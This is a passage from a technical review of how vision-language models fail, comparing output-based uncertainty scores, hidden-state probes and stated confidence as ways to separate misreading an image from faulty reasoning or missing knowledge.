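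Editing the hidden states had a modest effect. Swapping the two objects' depths at layer 12, with an edit four times the natural size, changed 6.7% to 8.8% of answers about which object was closer, compared with 2.1% to 2.9% for a random edit. The effect was gone by layer 20.

More fundamentally, these two models could not reason from a correct layout even when they had one. Given the true ground coordinates and no picture, they judged only 53.0% and 55.8% of the statements correctly, so it would be wrong to call their layout "available but overridden". With coordinates and a definition of each relation, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were 99% to 100% accurate, compared with 78% to 86% from the picture on the same set of statements. These three models mostly had trouble working out the layout from the picture.

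### Overridden readings look like misreadings

Suppose Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers "two" for the three-legged ostrich, although a probe found "three" halfway through the language model. Every method that assigns blame from outside the model would probably classify this as a perceptual error. If the model's description mentions two legs, a judge will mark it as false, and a text-only reasoner will reach the wrong answer from it. If someone tells the model that the ostrich has three legs, it will presumably answer correctly, which also suggests a perceptual error.

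The label is right in the sense used so far, since the model misreported what was in the image. But it doesn't distinguish an error in the encoder from one in a later stage. A sharper photograph would help if the third leg were too blurred for the encoder to capture, but would do little if the encoder had captured it and the model had then defaulted to the usual number. Telling the model to ignore a misleading cue may not help either. When Zou and Marttinen told Qwen3-VL-8B not to rely on size or height, its accuracy on the misleading-height scenes fell from 42.8% to 36.0%.

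To tell whether a model failed to register a leg or registered it and then overrode it, researchers need access to the model's internal states and evidence that those states depend on the image and affect the answer. Outside researchers can't access those states in closed models like Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, so a perceptual error in one of those models could be either kind.

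## Uncertainty scores computed from the model's outputs

Users of a closed model can see its text and sometimes the probability of each token, but not the internal activations they would need to train a probe. Most practical uncertainty scores use only the text and token probabilities. Several predict wrong answers fairly well, but it is much less clear whether any can distinguish a doubtful reading of a gauge from a doubtful calculation.

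### Four ways to score an answer

Answer-token probability measures how likely the model considered the words of its own answer. For an answer *y* of *L* tokens and an input *x*, it is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x)$$

The product of token probabilities tends to be low for long answers, so researchers often average over the tokens instead. The score requires no model runs beyond the one that generates the answer. If the model answers immediately, the score mixes uncertainty about the image with all other uncertainty. If the model writes a reasoning trace first, *x* includes the trace, and the score mostly reflects how well the answer follows from it.

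Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one when the model answers the same question several times, choosing its words partly at random. Ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, although they can run in parallel. Agreement can be computed from the answer text alone, so it works with closed models. It reflects any uncertainty that makes the answer vary between runs, whatever its source.

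Exact matching would count "0.5 bar" and "half a bar" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning. Another language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the groups, with each group's share of the answers as its probability. The comparisons require extra computation, and the score reflects the same uncertainty as agreement does.

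The fourth approach is to blur, darken or cover the image and measure how much the answer or its probability changes. This takes at least one extra run. A changed answer shows only that the model was using something that the change to the image removed, although this approach looks like the best candidate for measuring perceptual uncertainty because only the image has to change. For example, a model that reads a small gauge correctly will still change its answer once blur hides the needle. Disturbing the image won't change the answer of a model that says "10:10" for every clock.

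### Ten answers to the boiler question

Suppose a model answers the boiler question ten times and misreads the needle as 1.0 bar every time. It subtracts correctly in nine answers, writing "0.5 bar" in six and "half a bar" in three, and incorrectly in one, writing "0.6 bar". Exact matching gives 60% agreement. Grouping by meaning gives 90% agreement and a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits, so the wrong answer gets a fairly low uncertainty score.

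The table compares this case with two others, in which the model gives the right answer, 0.7, six times and 0.5 four times:

| What happens in the ten runs | Agreement by meaning | Semantic entropy (bits) | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reads the needle as 1.0 every time and slips once in the subtraction | 90% | 0.47 | 0.5 (wrong) |
| It reads the needle as 0.8 six times and 1.0 four times | 60% | 0.97 | 0.7 (right) |
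| It reads 0.8 every time, but recalls the maker's figure as 1.5 six times and 1.3 four times | 60% | 0.97 | 0.7 (right) |

Both scores rank the wrong answer as the most reliable. Taking more samples would not help, because the model makes the same misreading every time. The scores also cannot distinguish the second case from the third.

Sorting the answers by the needle reading written in each trace would distinguish these two cases, provided the answers depended on those written readings. It would still miss the first case, because a reading that never varies contributes no perceptual uncertainty.

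### Reasoning inflates token probability

*The Cost of Reasoning* tested these scores on four open models with and without step-by-step reasoning. It measured them with the prediction rejection ratio, which starts by discarding a model's answers from the least to the most confident and tracking the error rate among those that remain. The ratio compares the resulting improvement over random discarding with the improvement from a perfect ranking. Zero is no better than random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning changed the ratios as follows:

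| Benchmark | Token probability | Agreement across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (questions needing outside knowledge) | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming breeds) | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

When models answered without reasoning, token probability ranked answers better than agreement on all four benchmarks and used a tenth of the compute. Agreement was better on all four when the models reasoned. The gap was widest for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, with token probability scoring 0.011 on MathVista and agreement scoring 0.767.

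Reasoning seems to inflate confidence because the trace already contains the answer. To test this, *The Cost of Reasoning* masked every mention of the predicted answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's traces and recalculated the probability of the same final answer. On the 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the trace mentioned the answer, the ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer traces tended to come with lower confidence, so length can't explain the inflation.

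*The Cost of Reasoning* therefore recommends agreement for models that reason. The pet photographs, which served as a control because naming a breed takes little reasoning, are an important exception. Reasoning made agreement worse at ranking answers on the pet photographs for all four models, and better on the other three benchmarks for all four. The decline is not certain, because a second measure, rank correlation, fell on the pet photographs for only two of the models. Still, one would expect this pattern if sampling many traces mainly revealed uncertainty about the reasoning. Two traces can easily take different routes through a calculation while repeating the same mistake about the picture.

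### Dark photographs and confident answers

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested how the scores respond when only the image gets worse. Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM each identified the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then degraded the photographs with compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation and reduced resolution, each at three levels, for 3,800 predictions in all.

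Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence was nearly useless, averaging between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. The average token probability of the same answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of up to 0.99. SmolVLM rarely gave a usable number, so the comparison between the two kinds of confidence is based on Qwen2-VL-2B alone.

Many of the AUROCs also rest on very few mistakes. On the clean photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B was 99% accurate, so the reported 0.92 means that its single wrong answer had a lower probability than about 92% of the right ones. Another mistake might have scored quite differently. These are the conditions in which the model made more errors:

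| Condition | Approximate errors | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The first four rows together are reasonable evidence for token probability, but its advantage disappears in the last row, the only one with many errors. There, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, yet average token probability fell by only 0.057 and stated confidence by 0.029. SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42% under the same conditions, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54.

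These extra errors must be perceptual, because the model had answered almost all the same questions correctly in good light. A useful measure of perceptual uncertainty should have risen sharply, but neither score did. Adjusting confidence on clean images cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.090 to 0.002 on those images, but raised it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. Ferdous sensibly recommends checking the quality of the photograph before giving it to the model.

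### Disturbing the image on purpose

Deliberately disturbing an image may reveal uncertainty even when the model's confidence doesn't fall on poor images. *VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) blurs the image to five different levels, pairs each version with a reworded question, and calculates semantic entropy over the five answers. In one of the paper's examples, plain resampling produced much the same wrong answer each time, as in the first boiler case, while the disturbed inputs produced varied answers, which exposed the error.

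The method classified answers as right or wrong more accurately than plain semantic entropy for all ten models on all four benchmarks tested. The largest tests of its design used LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 218 questions of MM-Vet:

| What changes between samples | Answers correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Neither input (plain semantic entropy) | 72.5% |
| Question only | 74.3% |
| Image only | 77.1% |
| Both | 82.1% |

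The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Zhang and colleagues flag an answer as wrong when its entropy exceeds 1, and use this cut-off throughout. Disturbing the inputs makes answers vary more, so more of them exceed the cut-off. If a model gets most questions wrong, flagging more answers will improve the result even when entropy is no better at ranking wrong answers above right ones. AUROC would have avoided this problem. The gain also depends heavily on the settings. The result was 73.4% when a larger model reworded the questions and 74.3% with a narrower range of blur, both close to the 72.5% for plain semantic entropy.

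The middle rows are the most relevant to separating the sources of doubt. Variation in the model's answers under blur alone could serve as a perceptual score, and variation under rewording alone could show whether the model is unsure what the question means. But Zhang and colleagues measured only how well each predicted errors of any kind. They did not check whether the errors found through blur were mainly misreadings of the image.

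Other researchers have trained models to lose confidence when the image gets worse. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, added noise to the parts of images that held the key evidence and found that accuracy dropped sharply while confidence hardly moved. They measure confidence over the whole response, including the reasoning:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

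Here *T* is the number of tokens in the response, and the inner sum covers the *k* most probable tokens at each position. *C* is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the others then have very low probabilities. Most steps in a trace are reasoning rather than perception, so uncertainty about the image may have little effect on the average.

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of original and noisy images. The reward was higher when confidence fell more on the noisy image, and when the model was confident in right answers and unconfident in wrong ones. The results below are for visual mathematics problems, before and after training:

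| Image | Change in confidence from the original image | ECE (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 64.6 → 62.2 | 54.8 → 59.4 |
| Noise | −0.32 → −1.39 | 66.2 → 63.8 | 60.0 → 60.2 |
| Parts covered | −0.24 → −1.13 | 66.2 → 65.1 | 53.9 → 56.3 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 → −1.29 | 65.0 → 64.2 | 55.2 → 57.3 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 → −0.86 | 65.4 → 63.1 | 60.0 → 61.7 |

Confidence became much more sensitive to the image but only slightly better at identifying errors. On noisy images, the drop in confidence more than quadrupled, while AUROC barely changed and ECE stayed above 60%. The model may have learned partly to lower its confidence on any altered image, whether or not it could still find the answer there. The reward ties confidence to correctness only on the original images, so it doesn't encourage confidence on noisy images that remain readable.

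*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Yang and Zhu, 2026) applies a similar idea to the confidence that a model states in words. The method penalises the model unless its confidence on the clean image exceeds its confidence on the corrupted one by a margin that grows with the damage. This improved calibration in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-3.5-8B with little change in accuracy. But the method also penalises the model for keeping the same confidence when the damage leaves the relevant detail clear, as when only the wall behind the gauge is blurred. Xiao and colleagues also use disturbed images, but to train a separate visual confidence.

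### Two numbers for one uncertainty

*FUSE* computes the input part of its score with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a mean and a variance. This turns the vectors for the image and question into probability distributions, and wider distributions mean more uncertainty. For the answer part, *FUSE* samples 50 answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B, represents each one by a hidden state, and measures the volume these hidden states span.

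Zhang and Carlone then treat both parts as estimates of a single unknown quantity, the overall uncertainty *u*. They fit the input part to predict the spread of the answers.

The input part also predicts errors strangely. The table shows AUROC on three sets of questions about photographs, with semantic entropy for comparison:

| Score | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FUSE*, input part alone | 0.322 | 0.230 | 0.283 |
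| *FUSE*, answer part alone | 0.853 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| *FUSE*, both parts | 0.883 | 0.761 | 0.796 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.840 | 0.712 | 0.757 |

An AUROC of 0.230 means that the input part of the uncertainty score was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Reversing it would give 0.770 on OK-VQA, better than the full method. But Zhang and Carlone also report that error rates rise with the input part when they group answers into bins, which is hard to reconcile with these AUROCs. One of the measures may have its direction reversed by mistake. Whether or not it does, the results don't show that the input part measures how ambiguous the image is.

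*FUSE* can also fail in the same way as agreement. Asked how many calories a meal contained, the model gave "1000" in all five of the answers shown. The answer was wrong, but *FUSE* gave it an uncertainty of only 0.10.

### Perception and decision scores for a robot

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang et al., 2024) comes closer to separating perceptual from inferential uncertainty. Its system uses LLaVA-1.5-7B to plan a vehicle's next moves from a camera image. The system gives each image a perception score and each plan a decision score, and a higher score on either means less uncertainty.

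The perception score uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's raw confidence into a list of labels with a known error rate. For each image in a set with known labels, one computes 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label. If 90% of these values are below 0.6, then a list of every label with confidence above 0.4 will include the true label for about 90% of new images, provided they come from the same distribution as the original set.

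Bhatt and colleagues run this procedure in reverse. A classifier attached to the vision encoder assigns a confidence to each possible label for an object. They find the cut-off that leaves only the top label on the list, and the score is the share of calibration values below that cut-off. They calibrated the score on about 3,000 objects in 542 simulated driving images.

They describe the score as a lower bound on the chance that the top label is right, but conformal prediction doesn't guarantee this. It guarantees only an error rate chosen before seeing the new image, and only on average across images. Suppose the classifier gives 0.50 to "pedestrian" and 0.45 to "cyclist", so the cut-off is 0.55. If most calibration images were easy, 85% of their values might be below 0.55. The object would then get a perception score of 0.85, even though the classifier gives the two labels nearly equal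 probabilities.

For the decision score, the model writes a plan and then answers whether the plan follows a set of traffic rules, such as always waiting for pedestrians. The probability the model assigns to "yes" is its raw confidence. To calibrate this confidence, Bhatt and colleagues converted plans for 400 images into a formal representation and used a program to check them against ten rules, so people did not have to label the plans.

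When the perception score is below 0.7, the vehicle takes another image, for example by turning its camera. Separately, the researchers fine-tuned the part of the model that writes the plans. The average scores on 50 real driving scenes show the effect of each change:

| System | Perception score | Decision score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.842 | 0.279 |
| Original model, with another look when needed | 0.936 | 0.306 |
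| Fine-tuned model, with another look when needed | 0.936 | 0.955 |

Taking another image raised both scores, so the decision score can change when only perception improves. The change was small here, but in simulation another look reduced decision uncertainty by 35%. This makes sense because the decision score estimates whether the whole plan is safe, and a plan based on a misread scene is less likely to be safe. The score is therefore closer to measuring total uncertainty than the uncertainty that remains once the scene is clear.

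Fine-tuning raised only the decision score. The perception score could not have changed, because it comes from the vision encoder alone and the fine-tuning altered only the text generator, so the result doesn't show a successful separation in the other direction. Because the perception score depends only on the encoder, it also can't show whether the language model uses what the encoder detects, and a planner that overlooks a clearly visible pedestrian could still get a high perception score.

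The scores may still be useful in practice. The fine-tuned model broke a rule in 4 of the 50 scenes, and all four plans had decision scores below the 0.7 cut-off, so the system would have blocked them. Testing whether the scores separate perceptual from inferential uncertainty would require keeping the same 50 images and making only the driving task harder, for instance by adding rules that depend on objects the model already recognises. It would also require a perception score computed from the planner's description of the scene, because a score from the encoder alone would stay the same whatever the task.

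## Predicting the kind of failure from internal states before the answer

Scores computed from a model's outputs measure its uncertainty but rarely identify the cause. Vo and colleagues tried to predict the cause from the model's internal states, before it generated any of its answer. They used factual questions about things in photographs, such as where an animal lives or which collection a painting belongs to. Such questions need little reasoning, so their method separates perceptual errors from knowledge failures. It has no category for inferential errors and would mostly count them as knowledge failures.

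### Five outcomes

One of their questions shows a temple tree frog and asks in which part of the world the animal lives. The answer is Taiwan. Each model goes through up to four tests:

1. The model must answer yes when asked whether the animal is a temple tree frog, and no when asked the same about three other animals from the same broad group. If it gets any of these wrong, the outcome is *unknown entity*.
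2. If the model passes, the researchers make copies of the photograph with more and more blur, noise, compression and loss of resolution. The first copy in which the model no longer recognises the frog becomes a separate test item, with the outcome *visual-evidence failure*.
3. The model answers the original question from the clear photograph. "Taiwan" is a *success*.
4. If the answer is wrong, the researchers name the frog in the question and ask again, with the photograph still in view. A right answer now means *unrecallable fact*, one that the model had stored but did not retrieve from the picture. Another wrong answer means *unknown fact*.

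Vo and colleagues ran these tests on Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision. They used 2,116 questions about plants and animals from iNaturalist and 4,863 from PopVQA, a set about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings that Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. They had already removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white image. The table shows the range across the four models, leaving out the corrupted copies:

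| Outcome | PopVQA (%) | iNaturalist (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Success | up to 34.9 | up to 20.8 |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |

On these questions, then, the models more often lacked the fact than failed to recognise what they were looking at. But the recognition test is fairly easy. Random guessing would pass it at most 11% of the time, but a model could pass just by noticing that the animal is a frog if the other three names belong to salamanders. By this test, the models recognised 77% to 91% of the PopVQA entities. When Cohen and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, an older model, to name the entities without options, it named only 3,143 of 15,395, or 20%. That gap is very large, although the models and the selection of questions differ.

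An easy recognition test also distorts the later labels. If a model can identify the animal in a picture only as some kind of frog, naming the species in the question gives it information it failed to get from the picture. If it then answers correctly, the case counts as an unrecallable fact, even though the original problem was perceptual. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pass the recognition check even if it identifies the entity too coarsely.

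### Reading the outcome in advance

To predict these outcomes, Vo and colleagues run the model on the image and question, stop before it generates anything, and record hidden states from several late layers of the language model. The most useful states were those at the last image token and those at the last eight tokens of the prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole question.

They train a separate probe for each decision in the sequence of tests. Let *r* be the predicted probability that the model recognises the entity, *v* the probability that corruption is to blame if it does not, *s* the probability of a right answer if it does, and *u* the probability that a wrong answer is due to an unrecallable fact. Multiplying along the branches gives a probability for each outcome. The last column shows an example with *r* = 0.8, *v* = 0.5, *s* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.4:

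| Outcome | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | (1 − *r*)*v* | 0.10 |
| Unknown entity | (1 − *r*)(1 − *v*) | 0.10 |
| Success | *rs* | 0.24 |
| Unrecallable fact | *r*(1 − *s*)*u* | 0.22 |
| Unknown fact | *r*(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) | 0.34 |

The prediction here would be an unknown fact, although the probes give it a probability of only about one in three.

Vo and colleagues evaluate the probes with PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. One ranks the items by the probe's score and moves a cut-off down the ranking. Precision is the share of items above the cut-off that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that lies above the cut-off. PR-AUC is the average precision across all levels of recall. On the scale used here, a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random ranking scores the percentage of items in the target class.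 This chance level varies with the target class, so a PR-AUC is hard to interpret without it.

These are the best results for each decision, averaged over the four models, with the published chance levels. The last column gives the best result from anything computed after the model had answered:

| Decision | Best states | PR-AUC | Chance | From the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 | 77.7 |
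| Corrupted image or unknown entity | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 | 59.1 |
| Right or wrong, once recognised | Last eight tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 | 56.2 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | Last eight tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 | 52.4 |

The result for right and wrong answers is solid. The last image token did much worse on this decision, at 36.0, which makes sense because the image comes before the question in most of these models, so the state at that token can't reflect which fact the question asks for. Rather surprisingly, ten standard output-based scores, including semantic entropy, were all at about chance on this decision, although similar scores predict errors fairly well on other benchmarks.

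Combining the four probes gave an average PR-AUC of 49.2 over the five outcomes, compared with 41.2 for a single classifier that chose among all five at once. Chance is 20, because the chance PR-AUC for each outcome is its share of the examples, and the five shares add up to 100. The sequence of decisions may explain only part of the 8-point gain over the single classifier, since the combined system could use image-token states for some decisions and question-token states for others, while the single classifier could use only one kind.

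### Detecting corruption instead of failure

The score of 97.0 may not mean that a probe can tell when a model should ask for a better photograph. Every visual-evidence failure in the data is an artificially corrupted image, and every unknown entity appears in a clean one. A probe could therefore tell them apart by detecting noise and blur, without any information about whether the model can still recognise the subject. Probes trained only on PopVQA still scored 84.9 on iNaturalist, but both datasets had the same kind of corruption, so this doesn't settle whether the probes detect anything more.

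A better test would include corrupted images that the model still recognises. The procedure already produces plenty of them, since the model still recognises many photographs after the first level of corruption and some after all four. A probe that detects corruption rather than lost evidence would wrongly flag these images.

The same problem affects the recognition result, because the corrupted images also count as unrecognised. Vo and colleagues kept equal numbers of corrupted images and unknown entities, so each group makes up half of the unrecognised items. One can therefore work out the score of a probe that detects corruption perfectly and ranks everything else at random. For Gemma, 78.5% of the items were recognised and 10.75% were unknown entities, so such a probe would score 78.5 / (78.5 + 10.75), or 88.0%. The table compares this with the real probe on the last image token:

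| Model | Chance | Detecting corruption only | Real probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 78.5 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.0 | 83.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 82.1 | 90.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 66.3 | 79.7 | 86.1 |

For Qwen2.5-VL and Llama, the probe must have detected something about recognition in clean photographs. For Gemma, detecting corruption could explain the whole result. For Qwen3-VL, the probe did slightly worse than chance, and the best alternative, which used the last eight tokens and the model's attention, reached 87.1.

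### Two chance levels that look exchanged

Two of the published chance levels don't fit the data. With equal numbers of corrupted images and unknown entities, chance for telling them apart should be about 50, but the published figure is 31.4. The published chance level for telling apart the two kinds of factual failure is 49.8, but the shares of outcomes imply that unrecallable facts make up only 17% to 36% of these failures. Chance should therefore be in that range, or between 64 and 83 if unknown facts are the target class.

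The two figures seem to be swapped. The last-image-token probe's score of 33.2 on the factual decision supports this. If the classes were evenly split, an uninformative probe would score 50, and the worst possible ranking, with every item from the wrong class first, would score 1 − ln 2, or about 31. A trained probe is very unlikely to come that close to the worst ranking. If chance is really 31.4, the probe is simply uninformative, as expected for a state the model computes before it processes the question.

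If the chance figures were swapped, the 97.0 is still far above chance, and the 53.5 is 22 points above chance instead of four. Vo and colleagues call this second signal weak and may be underrating it. Even so, a classifier trained on the model's generated answers reached 51.7, so reading the internal states in advance would save time more than it would improve the diagnosis.

### Sending each question to a remedy

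Vo and colleagues then used the predictions to choose a remedy. If the probes predict success, the model's answer stands. Otherwise GPT-5 steps in, and the original model answers again:

- For a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 generates a clearer version of the image.
- For an unknown entity, GPT-5 looks at the image and names and briefly describes what it shows.
- For an unrecallable fact, the original model names the entity, and GPT-5 puts that name into the question without adding any facts.
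- For an unknown fact, the original model names the entity, and GPT-5 supplies one to three relevant facts about it.

Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points for every model on both datasets. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, went from 4.8% to 39.6% on iNaturalist and from 31.5% to 62.3% on PopVQA.

Much of this improvement must come from GPT-5's knowledge. Once GPT-5 has written that the temple tree frog lives in Taiwan, the smaller model only has to copy the answer. The unknown-fact remedy contributed the largest share of the gain in most cases. Adding the entity's name to the question can correct only unrecallable facts, which were at most 21% of the questions. At least roughly 10 points of the gain must therefore have come from remedies in which GPT-5 added information. The repaired images may also contain some of GPT-5's knowledge, because a model that recognises a blurred landmark can redraw details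 missing from the blurred image.

The experiment compares accuracy only before and after the remedies. To show that the diagnosis helps, it would also need to test giving every question the same remedy, or assigning the remedies at random. Supplying facts every time might work just as well, because a relevant fact also helps a model that couldn't retrieve it. The main benefit of the probes would then be fewer calls to GPT-5, which is useful but wouldn't show that the probes find the cause of each failure.

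### Predicting errors without their cause

An earlier study, *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), aimed only to predict whether a model would hallucinate. It trained probes on eight models, using 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. The probes used three kinds of internal state from before the model generated any tokens: the average output of the vision encoder, the state at the last image token, and the state at the last token of the question. A GPT-4 judge labeled which answers contained hallucinations and agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a sample of 200.

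The last question token was by far the best predictor, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.93 for seven of the models but 0.61 for FastVLM-7B. The encoder output averaged 0.69, although it reached 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Even with AUROCs this high, a probe can give many false warnings when most answers are fine. At the best cut-off for each of the seven models, the probe caught 57% to 80% of the hallucinations, but only 49% to 57% of its warnings were correct. A system that refused to answer after every warning would withhold nearly one good answer for every hallucination it prevented.

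The mixture of benchmarks probably helps the probes too. Hallucination rates ranged from 6% to 47% between subject areas, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising the type of question. Within areas, AUROC was 0.86 for attributes such as colour and number but only 0.69 for knowledge and identity, the area closest to Vo and colleagues' questions. It was 0.46 for video and temporal order, though that area had only 170 questions.

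The encoder's output can predict a hallucination that has nothing to do with seeing. For example, if a model knows little about minor celebrities, a clear portrait of one predicts a wrong answer to a question about that person. The prediction alone therefore doesn't support Kogilathota and colleagues' suggestion that the failure may be perceptual.

Results from text-only models give another reason not to infer the cause of an error from a general error score. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to mathematics problems by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They had the models continue from many points in each reasoning trace to distinguish two kinds of failure. In some traces, a single step had made a correct answer almost impossible to reach, while others were near misses that another attempt might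 well have solved. For the 8B model, a probe trained to predict correctness scored a trace of the first kind higher than a near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but different labels and other training choices, did so only 40% of the time. Which kind of failure looked more confident therefore depended on how the researchers had trained the probe.

### Recognised, but too late

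Unrecallable facts are the hardest of Vo and colleagues' outcomes to classify as perceptual or inferential. The model can identify the frog in the picture and can say where it lives when given its name, but it answers the same question wrongly when shown the frog instead. Cohen and colleagues studied this gap by keeping only the entities that a model could name from the picture, then asking the same factual questions with the entity either named or shown. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when the entity was named and 27.6% when it was shown. The gap was 12 points for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B and 4 for Qwen2-VL. When asked for the spouse or parent of someone in a picture, the models often named the pictured person instead.

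To find out when recognition happens, Cohen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on one picture and replaced its image-token states at a single layer with those from another picture. The model named the entity in the second picture when that layer was in the first half of the network, but still named the one in the first picture when the layer was about 20 or later, out of 32. The entity's identity must therefore reach the rest of the prompt mainly in the layers just past the middle, which leaves few layers for retrieving a fact about it.

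*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a question names its subject in words, the language model retrieves facts about it in the early layers, at the position of the name. In LLaVA-style models, however, probes could not reliably identify a pictured subject until the middle or late layers, after the layers that retrieve those facts.

They tested this by copying the output of those early layers from the original text-only language model into three LLaVA models. They used questions that the text-only model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. Copying corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied to random positions. Late recognition therefore seems to cause some of these failures, but probably well under half.

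Cohen and colleagues also found that, in two versions of LLaVA-MORE, some entities were recognisable even with the image-token states frozen in the first few layers. If a shortage of remaining layers were the whole problem, the gap between names and pictures should have been smaller for these entities, but it was slightly larger, at about 18 points compared with 15 and 17 for the rest. The researchers suggest that the identity may be present early in the image tokens but still reach the question tokens late.

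*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) found a similar delay in PaliGemma-3B, which attended most to the image in its last few layers. But the experiments mostly involved counting objects in a picture, so they show late use of the image more than late retrieval of facts.

The delay does not occur in every model. Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision language models with their text-only counterparts. Eleven did worse from pictures, but six of those lost five points or less. Gemma-3-12B scored 40% either way, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell only from 30% to 28%. In both models, probes could identify the entity from the earliest layers.

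These are two of the four models that Vo and colleagues tested, and at least 13% of the outcomes for each were unrecallable facts. Late recognition is therefore a poor explanation for that label in these models. The coarse recognition test could explain some cases. Chance could explain others, because they repeated only the questions that a model had got wrong, and some answers change on any second attempt.

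Where late recognition occurs, it is a knowledge failure with a visual cause. The model has interpreted the image correctly, so a sharper photograph wouldn't help, and its reasoning contains no false step to correct. Having the model write the entity's name before answering should help, because its early layers can then process the name as text. Venhoff and colleagues found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised LLaVA-1.5-13B from 28% to 37%, while its text-only counterpart gained one point. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, three times as much as its text-only counterpart, even though it recognises entities early, so written reasoning must also help in some other way.

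## Asking a model for separate visual and reasoning confidence

Asking a model how confident it is is simpler than probing and also works with closed models. Most studies ask for one number about the final answer, but some ask for two, one about what the image shows and one about the reasoning. In the boiler example, a visual confidence of 0.3 with a reasoning confidence of 0.9 would suggest taking a better photograph. Separate numbers are useful only if the visual one depends on how well the model has read the gauge.

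### How well one stated confidence works

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, asked ten commercial and open models to reason step by step, answer and state their confidence. Most were badly overconfident. The table shows six of them on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions about images:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
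| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 78 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 86 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7 | 0.496 | 88 |

The last column equals the model's average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on that average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 39% of the time, but its average stated confidence was apparently about 88%, not far below o1's 95%.

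OpenAI's o3 did much better than o1, although their accuracy was similar. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to o3's ability to use images within its reasoning. But only o3 and o4-mini had this ability among the models in the study, and both are closed models from OpenAI, so other differences in training could explain the result.

The results on MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, may exaggerate the models' overconfidence because the scoring may have rejected some correct answers. All ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.5%, though it scored 68.2% in Wang and colleagues' tests.

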